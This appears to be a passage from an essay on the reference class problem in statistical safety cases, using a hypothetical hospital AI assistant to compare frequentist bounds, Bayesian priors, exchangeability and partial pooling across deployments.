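Lawyers face the same problem, and their opponents can challenge the comparison group they choose. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. To make her background risk look low, she compares herself with women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes, which would put her in a higher-risk group.

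Cheng proposes to settle such disputes in the way that statisticians choose between models. A model with too few variables misses real patterns. One with too many is overfitted, which means that it treats random noise as a pattern and predicts new cases badly. He argues that a class can be too broad or too narrow for the same reasons. As Buchholz explains, Cheng recommends measures such as the Akaike information criterion,

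$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{L},$$

where $k$ is the number of quantities the model estimates and $\hat{L}$ is the probability of the data under the best-fitting estimates. The model with the lowest value wins.

The developer can compare three models. One uses a single failure rate for every deployment, another uses separate rates for hospitals and everything else, and the third also splits hospitals by whether the assistant can change records. Going from one rate to two lowers the AIC by about 8.6. Going from two to three raises it by about 1.5, because the fit improves too little to offset the penalty for estimating another rate. Cheng's method therefore selects class B. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010), a reply to Cheng, offers a related method that starts with every variable the data can support and discards the irrelevant ones. With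 this record, it would probably lead to B too.

The AIC measures expected predictive accuracy, not whether the failure rate at one hospital could exceed a limit. If the true rate in class C were 20 per 10,000, twice the limit, the developer would have a 30% chance of seeing no failures in 600 tasks, and the AIC would again favour B. Cheng also acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the single best model. His method compares only the classes that someone has proposed. That may be enough in court, where each side proposes its own, but a developer often writes a safety case alone. A regulator relying on Cheng's method would therefore have to propose rival classes.

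### Neural networks as choosers of classes

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes escape the trade-off between close match and sample size. Recording many features of each case allows very narrow classes, and having many cases gives reliable statistics. Classical methods overfit when the number of features is large relative to the number of cases, but some large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. One explanation is that the usual training procedure tends towards solutions with small weights, so irrelevant features have little or no effect on the prediction.

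Buchholz limits this claim to certain settings with very detailed data. The new cases must also come from the same distribution as the training data, and small changes to the input can fool some networks. Roth and Tolbert reject even the limited claim, because equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same person. If so, training a network only replaces the problem of choosing a class with the problem of choosing a network.

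If the developer trained a network on the million recorded tasks to predict which new ones will fail, it might find useful patterns, but it couldn't make up for missing evidence about the new tasks. The network would have only 100 failures to learn from, 8 of them from hospitals and none from hospitals where the assistant can change records. The developer also doesn't know that tasks at the new hospital will come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

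### One prediction or many

Roth and Tolbert doubt that a network can solve the individual reference class problem, which is choosing the right class for a prediction about one person. They are more optimistic about the problem at scale, where two models that make many predictions might fit the data equally well but disagree about a large share of cases. They argue that statistical tools can resolve that disagreement.

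Suppose two models each assign a failure probability to every task. An analyst collects the tasks on which they differ by more than some margin $\epsilon$ and splits them by which model's figure is higher. In the larger group, the models' average predictions differ by more than $\epsilon$, so at least one average must be more than $\epsilon/2$ away from the actual failure frequency. The analyst measures that frequency, corrects the model that is wrong, and repeats the process. Each correction reduces a model's average squared error by a minimum amount. Since the error can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop, and the models then agree on nearly all tasks.

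In their example, the analyst wants two models to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. This takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 data points. Rare failures require far more data because they need a smaller margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points, failure rates of 1 and 50 per 10,000 would count as agreement. With a margin of 1 per 1,000 and models that already have a squared error of about 0.0004, the same formula gives roughly 2 billion tasks.

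A developer deploying an assistant in one new hospital faces the individual problem. The assistant will do thousands of tasks there, but Roth and Tolbert's procedure requires samples from the distribution being predicted, and the developer has none from the new hospital. Even if the old tasks were a fair sample of all hospital work, the models could still disagree on a small share of that work, and the new hospital's tasks could fall entirely within that share. A company that deploys the assistant in hundreds of hospitals could check and correct its predictions as results came in, but the first few hospitals still wouldn't know how safe the assistant was for them.

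### Choosing a class after seeing the data

So far, the developer has chosen a class in good faith, but one who wants the claim to succeed can look at the table, see that B passes and C doesn't, and then find reasons to prefer B. Reviewers would reject an absurd class, such as hospitals with blue doors. Cheng expects parties in court to anticipate such rejections and offer plausible classes that happen to favour them, in which case the jury's intuition is of little help.

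A developer can also define a new class that excludes the failures. Suppose all 8 hospital failures occurred at sites that use one brand of records software, where the assistant did 3,000 tasks. The new hospital uses another brand, so the developer excludes those sites. This leaves 17,000 tasks without a failure, and the bound drops from 7.2 to 1.8 per 10,000. The software may have caused the failures, but the affected sites will almost always have something in common that the new hospital lacks, so finding such a feature is weak evidence that it was the cause. The developer should test the explanation on new tasks at sites with other software.

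Philosophers have struggled to state a general rule against such classes. Thorn's example is the class containing one living dachshund, Flint, and all dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, but it is obviously no guide to how long Flint will live. Earlier theories excluded such classes by requiring "projectable" properties, suitable for generalising to new cases, but didn't explain which properties qualify. Model selection doesn't solve this either. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that criteria such as the AIC can't correct for overfitting when someone designs a model after seeing the data, or includes many candidates without a positive reason for considering them.

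One safeguard is to name the classes before looking at the failures, so that the developer can't choose boundaries based on them. This works best for records that don't exist yet, because a developer who has monitored the assistant for a million tasks already knows roughly where it fails. Naming a class in advance also doesn't make it relevant. Someone could honestly choose class A beforehand and still learn very little about how the assistant would perform in hospitals.

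Another option is to report every class that a reasonable reviewer might ask about. The reviewer would then see that the claim depends on ignoring class C. Reporting every class also allows a correction for the number tried, since each class is another chance to pass by luck, as is each retest of a new version. A standard correction divides the allowed 5% error among the classes. With three classes, this raises the bound for B only from 7.2 to about 8.3 per 10,000, so B still passes. The correction accounts for luck in the sample, but it can't show that B is the right class for the new hospital.

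The strictest policy is to require the claim to hold in every class on the list, so the highest upper bound determines the result. If one class has the same failure rate as the new hospital, and that rate is too high, the claim can succeed only if that class passes by luck. The chance of this is at most 5%, however long the list is. The policy fails if reviewers can add any class they like, because a class with no recorded tasks has an upper bound of 100%. The list therefore has to be finite, and each entry needs a reason why its defining feature might affect failures.

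Access to patient records clearly meets that test, so class C belongs on the list and the developer can't yet make the claim. About 2,400 more tasks in class C without a failure would bring its bound below 10 per 10,000, and a deployment that handles 200 tasks a day would complete them in 12 days. If one of the new tasks failed, the developer would need about 4,100 new tasks instead of 2,400. Choosing B to avoid so little extra testing would be hard to defend.

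### Risks without a close class

More data won't help if nothing like the outcome has ever happened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no usable reference class. They call the difference from other risks "a matter of degree, not kind", since choosing a class always involves judgement. For car insurance, they suggest, the estimated risk might vary by 20% depending on the dataset, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to classify, and extinction from AI is harder still. The hospital's bounds already vary far more than the car insurance estimates. The highest is about 40 times the lowest, although much of that gap reflects the small sample in class C.

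People have looked for a reference class for extinction from AI in animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They quote an opposing view from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. In his example, a forecaster in 2015 could compare a Greek exit from the eurozone with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions, even though no country had ever left. Tetlock thinks such comparisons are useful even for events like the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that extinction from AI is much less like any past event than a Greek exit or the Soviet collapse.

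A rough reference class can still rule out some estimates. If 300 AI deployments have run without a catastrophe and the next one is comparable, the 95% upper bound on its probability of catastrophe is about 1%. That is strong evidence against an estimate of 1 in 10, but it can't support a claim of less than 1 in 1,000. The bound also depends entirely on the next deployment being comparable, which it isn't if the new system can do dangerous things that none of the earlier ones could.

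## The argument from an updated prior

A Bayesian assessor doesn't have to choose between class B, which supports the developer's claim, and class C, which doesn't. She can let both records affect her belief about the new hospital and give more weight to the closer match. Her argument has five steps:

1. Before looking at the evidence, the assessor has defensible probabilities for the possible failure rates in the old settings and the new one.
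2. A model tells her how likely the old record is at each possible failure rate, and how the rates in the old settings bear on the rate in the new one.
3. So, by Bayes' theorem, she gives a probability of at least 95% to the new setting's failure rate being below the limit.
4. Other people have reason to accept her prior and her model.
5. So they have reason to accept the safety claim.

Step 3 is arithmetic once steps 1 and 2 are in place. The calculations below still assume that tasks fail independently and that reviewers notice every failure, and an assessor who doubts either assumption has to account for that in her model. Step 4 matters because the hospital or a regulator may hold a different prior from the assessor's.

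### A uniform prior and 600 clean tasks

Take class C first, and assume for now that the new hospital's failure rate equals the rate in that class. An assessor with a uniform prior treats every failure rate $q$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of 600 tasks without a failure is $(1-q)^{600}$, so her posterior is proportional to that quantity. Her probability that the rate is below some value $u$ is then

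$$1-(1-u)^{601}.$$

This reaches 95% when $u$ is 49.7 per 10,000. The frequentist bound solves the same equation with 600 in place of 601, which gives 49.8. The uniform prior has the same effect as one extra task without a failure.

Bayesians and frequentists get the same upper bound, 49.7 failures per 10,000, but interpret it differently. A Bayesian, unlike a frequentist, can say there is a 95% probability that this assistant's failure rate is below that bound. A Bayesian can also assign a probability, in this case 45%, to the developer's claim of fewer than 10 failures per 10,000.

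The agreement depends on the uniform prior, which is an odd belief. It implies that the assistant will probably fail about half its tasks, and it gives the developer's claim a probability of 1 in 1,000 before any evidence. An assessor who has no idea of the rate might instead spread her belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. If her range runs from 1 in a million to 1, the 600 clean tasks raise the claim's probability to 93%. If it starts at 1 in 100 million, they raise it to 96%, and the claim passes. The evidence is the same in both cases, and both priors are attempts to express ignorance.

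### An even chance of lasting as long again

The weakness of a clean record is easier to see when the assessor asks how long the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for $x$ hours without failing. They assumed that it fails at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$, so the probability of no failure in $x$ hours is $e^{-\lambda x}$. With a flat prior over $\lambda$, the posterior density is $x e^{-\lambda x}$. At any particular rate the program survives another $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging this over the posterior gives

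$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, x e^{-\lambda x}\, d\lambda = \frac{x}{x+t}.$$

When $t = x$, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again. Someone with no other knowledge who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion hours of failure-free operation.

At a site that handles 200 tasks a day, the hospital assistant completes 600 tasks in three days. On this reasoning, it has an even chance of working the next three days without a failure and about a 9% chance of working the next thirty days without one.

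Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is unrealistic, since an assessor nearly always knows something about how the developers built the software. So they worked out what an assessor must have believed before a test to reach the required confidence after it. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours, and the program has passed a test of only 1,000 hours. Under one prior that meets the requirement, the assessor already gave the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raised this to 50%. Under another, she started at 49.9%. In both cases, she had nearly all of her confidence before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini add that the Bayesian and frequentist answers generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is extremely strong, and a strong prior needs a scientific basis of its own.

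### Borrowing from other hospitals

The obvious basis for a stronger prior is the rest of class B. Outside class C, the assistant did 19,400 hospital tasks and failed 8 times. Littlewood and Strigini use gamma distributions as priors, which make the updating easy. A gamma prior works like an imaginary record of $a$ failures in $b$ tasks. After a real record of $x$ failures in $n$ tasks, the posterior is another gamma distribution with mean

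$$\frac{a+x}{b+n}.$$

If the assessor takes the other hospital tasks at full weight, then $a = 8$ and $b = 19{,}400$. Adding the 600 clean tasks from class C gives a posterior mean of 8/20,000, or 4.0 per 10,000. But she may think that tasks where the assistant couldn't change patient records are weak evidence about tasks where it can. She could then count those 19,400 tasks as only 1,000, with 0.41 failures to keep the failure rate the same. Her posterior mean becomes 0.41/1,600, or about 2.6 per 10,000.

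| Prior for class C | Posterior mean per 10,000 | 95% upper limit per 10,000 | Probability that the rate is below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 17 | 50 | 45% |
| Other hospital tasks, counted as 1,000 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 94% |
| Other hospital tasks at full weight | 4.0 | 6.6 | 99.9% |

Discounting the other hospitals' 19,400 tasks to the equivalent of 1,000 lowers the assessor's best estimate, because the 600 clean tasks then make up over a third of her evidence instead of 3%. It also makes her less certain, which raises her upper limit. The claim passes easily at full weight but just fails at 1,000 tasks, and the threshold is about 2,300. She can't determine from the data whether 19,400 tasks of one kind are equivalent to 1,000 of another kind or 3,000, so the result now depends on her choice of weight, as it previously depended on her choice of class. The choice of weight is more open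 to scrutiny, since a reviewer can see the figure and try others.

A small weight isn't always cautious. If the assessor counts the other hospital tasks as only 100, the probability that the rate is below the limit rises to 98%. This happens because her imaginary record then contains only 0.04 failures, and a gamma prior with so small an $a$ puts most of its probability close to a rate of zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn of a related problem. Statisticians often represent ignorance by making $a$ and $b$ as small as possible, so that the data "speak for themselves". This works once the system has failed a few times, but not when it has never failed, which is the case a developer hopes to present.

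### How an old record reaches a new setting

So far the assessor has assumed that the new hospital has the same failure rate as class C. To see what this assumption contributes, let $q_{\text{old}}$ be the rate in the old setting and $q_{\text{new}}$ the rate in the new one. All the data $D$ come from the old setting, so their probability depends on $q_{\text{old}}$ alone. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior for the new setting is

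$$p(q_{\text{new}} \mid D) = \int p(q_{\text{new}} \mid q_{\text{old}})\; p(q_{\text{old}} \mid D)\; dq_{\text{old}} .$$

The data appear only in the second factor, which describes the old setting. The first factor is what the assessor would expect of the new hospital if she knew the old rate exactly. It comes from her prior, and no amount of data from the old setting changes it.

At one extreme, she thinks the rates are independent. Then $p(q_{\text{new}} \mid q_{\text{old}})$ is just $p(q_{\text{new}})$, and her posterior for the new hospital is the same as her prior, even after a million recorded tasks. At the other extreme, she is certain that the rates are equal. Then every recorded task counts fully as evidence about the new hospital, and her posterior for it is the same as her posterior for the old setting.

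Most people's beliefs lie somewhere between. Suppose an assessor gives probability $s$ to the two rates being equal. If they aren't, she treats the new rate as a separate draw from the same prior, under which the claim has probability $c$. After seeing the old record, her probability that the claim is true of the new hospital is

$$s \cdot P(q_{\text{old}} \text{ is below the limit} \mid D) + (1-s)\,c .$$

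The old record doesn't change $s$, because it is equally probable whether or not the new hospital resembles the old ones. With $s$ at 80% and $c$ at 50%, a perfect record of any length leaves her no more than 90% confident. To reach 95%, she would have had to start out 90% sure that the rates were equal.

Data overwhelm priors, as Bayesians often reassure critics, when the data measure the quantity in question. Two people who begin with different beliefs about a coin, and rule nothing out, will end up close together after enough tosses. But suppose one assessor sets $s$ at 50% and another sets it at 90%, while both set $c$ at 50%. After a billion clean tasks in the old setting, they agree almost perfectly about $q_{\text{old}}$, yet one gives the claim about the new hospital 75% and the other 95%. Another billion old tasks won't bring them any closer on that claim. A trial at the new hospital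 would, because its results depend directly on $q_{\text{new}}$. Records from several hospitals could also show how much rates tend to vary between them.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by certification specialists from companies including Airbus, Thales and Renault, gives the two readings of probability different uses. The frequentist reading suits a component that engineers can test repeatedly, and the Bayesian reading can serve to extrapolate a component's failure rate from a well-known context to a new one. The paper doesn't explain how, and the formula above limits this use. Bayes' theorem supports the extrapolation only as far as the assessor already believes the two contexts are linked. A frequentist who adds the premise that the rates are equal can extrapolate just as far. The Bayesian reading does usefully let an assessor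 state a partial belief in that premise, but the reason for the belief has to come from elsewhere.

Sometimes the link is hard to spot because it is built into a rule that looks neutral. Littlewood and Strigini ask how far to trust a development method that has succeeded in all $n$ of its past projects. If each project succeeds independently with the same unknown probability, and the assessor begins with a uniform prior over that probability, the next project succeeds with probability

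$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

If the failure rate is known to be below the limit at eighteen hospitals, the rule gives a 95% probability that it is below the limit at the next one. But the developer needs a long record at each of the eighteen, and the rule assumes that the new hospital shares their unknown probability of success. Littlewood and Strigini think even this modest use is probably optimistic for software, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two products are, or the problems they solve. They ask whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that turns the pilot's movements into electrical commands, and if so, how similar.

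### The reference class inside the prior

Hájek has argued that Bayesians face the reference class problem as much as frequentists do. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, presents the argument as a dilemma. On the most permissive view, which Bruno de Finetti held, a person may have any degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability. She may be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided she gives 1% to its not exploding. This view avoids the reference class problem, but nobody has reason to rely on such probabilities. If evidence must constrain her beliefs, she has to know which frequencies should constrain them, so she must again choose between reference classes.

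A common Bayesian rule, that the assessor should take account of everything she knows, seems to settle the choice. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, points out that for a prediction about a single case, this rule amounts to Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest relevant class for which there is evidence. For the developer, that is class C, which has only 600 tasks, so the prior has to make up for the limited data.

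A Bayesian can reply that she can combine the classes instead of picking one. This improves on the rules that choose a single class. Under Kyburg's rule, reporting one end of an interval instead of both could move the developer from class B to class A, whereas a small change in the weight the Bayesian gives a class changes her posterior only slightly. But she still needs a reason for the weight, and it will be the same sort of reason that someone else would give for choosing B or C.

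Hájek's own reply is to treat every probability as conditional on something. The assistant then has one probability of failure given that its task is in a hospital, and another given that it can also change patient records. The two no longer conflict, because they are conditional on different things. He concedes that this doesn't settle which one a person should act on, and the hospital has to act on one.

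Medicine has had a similar argument about individual patients. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, starts from a chart that doctors show to patients considering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In a low-risk population, 3 people in 100 will have a heart attack within ten years, or 2 in 100 if everyone takes the drug. Doctors tend to treat the 3% as a propensity, a physical tendency in the individual patient's body, like the tendency of a loaded die to land on six. Fuller objects that heart attacks may not be a matter of chance once the state of a patient's arteries is fixed. Even if such tendencies exist, they may vary greatly between patients, and the study measured only the average. Across common patient groups, the rate of heart attack or stroke ranges from below 1% to above 50%.

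He recommends reading the 3% as a credence, the degree of belief that is reasonable for someone who has only the study to go on. The study is like an urn with 100 balls, 3 of them grey. Anyone who draws a ball without looking should be 3% confident that it is grey, although the ball itself has no 3% tendency to be grey. If the doctor has independent evidence about the patient, she can treat the 3% as a prior and update it.

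Devanesan accepts this for someone who knows nothing else, but objects that doctors nearly always know more. The patient may have diabetes, or smoke, or be an athlete, and each of those groups has its own rate. Calling the answer a credence doesn't provide a way to combine these rates. In his example, a patient takes two drugs. The doctor may know the effect of each drug alone, but together the effects could add up, cancel out or do harm. Without evidence about how the drugs interact, he says, the doctor can't rationally adopt any credence.

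Fuller seems right about what the number means, and the same reading applies to the hospital. A 4-in-10,000 posterior describes what the assessor has reason to believe about the new hospital, and the rate later recorded there may be very different. Devanesan is right that this doesn't tell her how to arrive at the number, but his claim about the two drugs goes too far. A doctor who doesn't know how they interact can still say that a mild side effect is more likely than a fatal one, and she can widen her range of estimates to reflect her uncertainty. Devanesan himself says that we form reasonably accurate beliefs about single cases all the time, or we couldn't safely step out of the front door.

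He proposes building a causal model, which describes what produces the outcome and how the causes interact, and using frequencies as evidence about the model. For the assistant, this would mean finding out why the 8 failures happened. If the assistant had confused patients with similar names, the developer could ask how often names repeat at the new hospital and whether anyone checks an entry before it goes into the notes. The answers would give the assessor reasons for her $p(q_{\text{new}} \mid q_{\text{old}})$, which the failure counts can't supply. With only 8 failures to study, the model would be rough, and it would include little about causes that haven't yet produced a failure.

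### What still divides the two schools

A Bayesian can use evidence that isn't a frequency. Suppose the developer has redesigned the assistant so that a clinician must confirm each change to a patient's record. This ought to reduce harmful errors, but the formula for a confidence bound can't account for it until new tasks come in. The Bayesian can shift her prior towards lower rates at once, but she has to decide how far, and engineers have a poor record of making such decisions. Littlewood and Strigini observe that people have made very strong claims for particular methods of building software, usually without much evidence. They also find that a good development process followed by a long test without failures justifies only somewhat more confidence than the test alone. Some standards exclude this kind of evidence altogether. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one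 that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from features such as a program's structure or the rate at which its developers find defects, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

The schools also disagree about whether it matters why a developer stopped collecting data. The hospital record contains 8 failures in 20,000 tasks. If the developer had planned to stop at 20,000 tasks, the frequentist 95% bound is 7.2 per 10,000. If it had planned to stop at the eighth failure, which happened to come at task 20,000, the bound is 6.6. A Bayesian reaches the same posterior in both cases, because the developer's plan has no effect on how often the assistant fails.

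A developer can improve its chance of passing by extending the test after each failure. To claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 tasks with 95% confidence, it needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure. If one task fails, it can continue to about 4,750 and make the same claim if no others fail. After a second failure, it can continue to about 6,300. Each of these records, taken alone, meets the 95% standard. But an assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three points, instead of the 5% it would have with a single planned stopping point, and the chance grows if the developer keeps going. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would be about 95% confident at each point, whether or not the developer had planned to stop there.

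A Bayesian can reply that if the regulator approves only systems with at least a 95% probability of meeting the limit, and its prior matches the actual mix of systems that developers submit, then at least 95% of the approved systems will meet the limit, whatever stopping rule the developers used. But a regulator reviewing AI assistants for hospitals probably doesn't know the mix, since few developers have submitted any. The frequentist guarantee doesn't require that knowledge. The regulator should therefore ask for the stopping rule in advance, which is little extra work for an honest developer.

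A regulator can check the frequency argument by counting the tasks, inspecting the failures and repeating the calculation, although the choice of class is still a judgement. A prior is harder to check in this way. The regulator could base one on past submissions, but it would have to decide which of them resemble the current one. Regulators have sometimes dealt with this difficulty by capping what anyone may claim. According to Littlewood and Strigini, draft guidance for Britain's nuclear industry in the early 1990s never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Delseny and colleagues list other practices used in place of a stated uncertainty, such as adding deliberate pessimism, limiting the assessment to foreseeable conditions and revising it after accidents.

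Some engineers reject any use of probabilities for design faults. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that practitioners they respect regard such numbers as a dangerous temptation to self-delusion. They replied that these critics still have to argue that their preferred practices lead to fewer accidents, which is itself a claim about probabilities. They also consider a calculation useful if it shows how little confidence the evidence supports.

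A regulator can at least work backward from the developer's final confidence to its prior, as Littlewood and Strigini did for the million-hour program. Suppose the rate at the new hospital is either 1 or 20 per 10,000, and the class C record applies there in full. The 600 clean tasks are about three times as likely at the lower rate. To be 95% sure of the lower rate after seeing them, the developer must have been 86% sure beforehand. The regulator can then ask what justified the 86%. If the developer can defend only part of an answer, conservative Bayesian inference lets it state that part and assume the worst about the rest.

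## What it takes for deployments to count as similar

Both arguments rely on the new hospital being similar to the old ones. But "similar" has at least three meanings, and they support very different conclusions.

Two deployments can be similar in three senses. Their failure rates may be equal, they may have different rates that come from a common distribution, or they may only share a description, such as hospitals using the assistant for clinical notes. A description is often all the developer has before the first task, and it can be a poor guide to the failure rate. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o got 9% of questions wrong on one reading-comprehension set and 45% wrong on another. Three other models got between 14% and 18% wrong on the second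 set.

### Exchangeable tasks and exchangeable hospitals

An assessor treats a series of tasks as exchangeable if her probabilities don't depend on their order. If one of three tasks failed, she thinks it equally likely to have been the first, the second or the third, so only the number of failures matters to her. If she thought the assistant got worse as its notes piled up, she would expect later tasks to fail more often and would not treat the tasks as exchangeable.

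De Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of such tasks as exchangeable must reason as if the tasks failed independently at a single unknown rate $q$. Her probability for any particular sequence of $n$ tasks with $s$ failures is then

$$\int_0^1 q^s (1-q)^{n-s}\, dF(q),$$

where $F$ is her prior for $q$.

A developer who treats the tasks from all hospitals as one exchangeable series assumes that the hospitals have equal failure rates, and can therefore add up their records. An assessor who expects the rates to differ can't do this, because a failure at one hospital raises her estimate of the chance of failure for the next task there more than for the next task elsewhere.

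She may still treat the *hospitals* as exchangeable, if swapping their names wouldn't change her probabilities before she sees any records. By an extension of de Finetti's result, she must then reason as if each hospital's rate were an independent draw from an unknown common distribution. Exchangeability describes her information, and the hospitals may still be very different. In the same way, someone with two sealed envelopes has no reason to prefer either, even if one contains a pound and the other a thousand.

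She loses this indifference as soon as she learns something relevant about one hospital. If the new hospital has unusually disorganised records, or will run a newer release of the model, she has a reason to expect a different rate there. The new hospital is then not exchangeable with the old ones, though they may still be exchangeable with each other.

### Counting tasks and counting hospitals

Suppose the 20,000 tasks in class B came from five hospitals, with 4,000 tasks each, and seven of the eight failures happened at one of them. The pooled 95% bound is still 7.2 failures per 10,000 tasks, which is below the developer's claimed limit of 10, but the failure rate at that one hospital was 17.5 per 10,000.

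This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If all five hospitals had the same failure rate, the probability that at least seven of eight failures would fall at a single hospital is about 1 in 2,400. The pooled bound still holds for the average failure rate across these five hospitals, but it may not hold for the new hospital, which isn't one of them.

If the developer counts hospitals instead of tasks, the sample size is five. One of the five was over the limit, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 66% on the share of such hospitals that are over it. Even if all five had been under the limit, the bound would be 45%. These bounds treat each hospital's observed rate as its true rate. A hospital with a true rate of exactly 10 per 10,000 has about an 11% chance of seven or more failures in 4,000 tasks, so the worst hospital might be within the limit. The hospital with one failure might be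 over it, since the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 12 per 10,000.

More tasks at the same five hospitals would settle those doubts, but would do little for a claim about hospitals in general. Suppose failure rates vary between hospitals with variance $\tau^2$, and the developer has $n$ tasks from each of $M$ hospitals. The variance of the average observed rate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Mn},$$

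where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single task's outcome within a hospital. The second term shrinks as the tasks accumulate, but the first shrinks only with more hospitals. In this example, the average is 4 per 10,000 with a standard error of about 3.4, and endless testing at the same five hospitals would reduce the error only to about 3.1. Treating all 20,000 tasks as independent gives a standard error of 1.4, which is far too small.

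Counting hospitals instead of tasks weakens the evidence for class C the most. Suppose all 600 of its tasks come from one of the five hospitals, which only recently let the assistant change patient records. If the assistant completed another 2,400 tasks there without a failure, the bound for class C would fall below the limit. But this would only show that the assistant is safe enough at that hospital, because the class would still contain a single deployment.

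### Partial pooling

A two-level model uses both counts. At the lower level, hospital $i$ has its own failure rate $q_i$, and the assistant fails $x_i$ times in $n_i$ tasks there. At the upper level, the rates are draws from a common distribution. A convenient choice is a beta distribution with mean $\mu$ and a number $\nu$ that says how tightly the rates cluster around it. Given $\mu$ and $\nu$, the estimate for hospital $i$ is

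$$\frac{\nu\mu + x_i}{\nu + n_i}.$$

The common distribution acts like adding $\nu$ imaginary tasks, which failed at the average rate, to each hospital's record. If $\nu$ is very large, every hospital gets the same estimate, which is complete pooling. If $\nu$ is zero, each hospital's estimate depends only on its own record. Values in between give partial pooling. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes that several textbook authors recommend partial pooling as the default in Bayesian analysis.

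Choosing $\mu$ and $\nu$ to match the average and spread of the five failure counts gives a $\mu$ of 4 per 10,000 and a $\nu$ of about 830 tasks.

| Hospital | Failures | Tasks | Own rate per 10,000 | Partially pooled rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 7 | 4,000 | 17.5 | 15.2 |
| Next | 1 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 0.7 |
| New | – | 0 | – | 4.0 |

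The best estimate of the new hospital's failure rate is 4.0 per 10,000, the same as the pooled rate for class B, but this estimate is much less certain than the pooled rate. The fitted distribution gives about a 12% chance that the hospital's rate is above 10 per 10,000. The developer therefore has about 88% confidence in the claim, but needs 95%.

Frequentists and Bayesians can both use this model. A frequentist estimates the distribution of rates from the records, as in the calculation above. A Bayesian puts a prior on $\mu$ and $\nu$ and averages over the values that fit the data. With five hospitals, the answers may differ noticeably, because the frequentist calculation treats a rough estimate as exact and the Bayesian one depends heavily on the prior. With hundreds of hospitals, the answers would be nearly the same. Both methods require the new hospital to be a plausible draw from the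 same distribution as the old ones.

Five hospitals are a very small sample for estimating a distribution. If the worst one had never become a customer, the developer would have 1 failure in 16,000 tasks, no sign that hospitals differ, and a pooled bound of about 3 per 10,000.

### Three earlier products with perfect records

Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, asked how much the perfect records of other software products can help in assessing a given product. In their two-level model, each product has its own probability of failing on a demand, and its failures are independent across demands. These probabilities are drawn independently from a distribution that characterises a family of products, such as those built by one team using one method. The assessor doesn't know the distribution, so she has a prior over the possible ones.

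They interpret similarity as indifference. Two products are similar to an observer if, before seeing either in operation, she would not favor either as the more reliable. They stress that she still knows that the products' actual reliabilities differ. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, apply the same mathematics to one product that moves to a new environment, which is the developer's situation. They warn that simply assuming equal reliability in both environments is misleading and gives optimistic results.

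For their numerical example, they imagined three earlier products that had each handled 10 million demands without a failure, and calculated the probability that a fourth would survive 10 million demands too. The family distribution was a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which correspond to $\mu\nu$ and $(1-\mu)\nu$ above. They tried twelve priors, each uniform over some region of values for $a$ and $b$. The first gave these results:

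| Evidence | Probability that the fourth product survives 10 million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Three earlier products with clean records | 75% |
| The fourth product's own clean record of 10 million demands | 96% |
| Both | 99% |

Nine of the twelve priors gave about 75% from the earlier products alone. The product's own clean record gave over 90% under every prior.

The other three priors gave higher confidence, but the assessor had almost all of it before seeing the evidence from the earlier products. One prior fixed $a$ and $b$ almost exactly, and gave 87% both before and after the evidence. An assessor who already knows how reliability varies within the family can't learn anything about the fourth product from the other three. The remaining two priors capped the family's average failure probability at about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. They gave 97% and 99.97% respectively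 after the evidence, and almost the same before it.

Littlewood and Wright conjectured that the number of products sets the limit. If $k-1$ products have each survived a long test, the probability that the next one survives an equally long test tends to $(k-1)/k$ as the test gets longer. A short calculation shows where this comes from. When $a$ is small and $b$ is close to 1, a product survives $n$ demands with a probability of about $n^{-a}$. If all values of $a$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a fourth product survives after three others have done so is about

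$$\frac{\int_0^1 n^{-4a}\,da}{\int_0^1 n^{-3a}\,da} \approx \frac{3}{4}.$$

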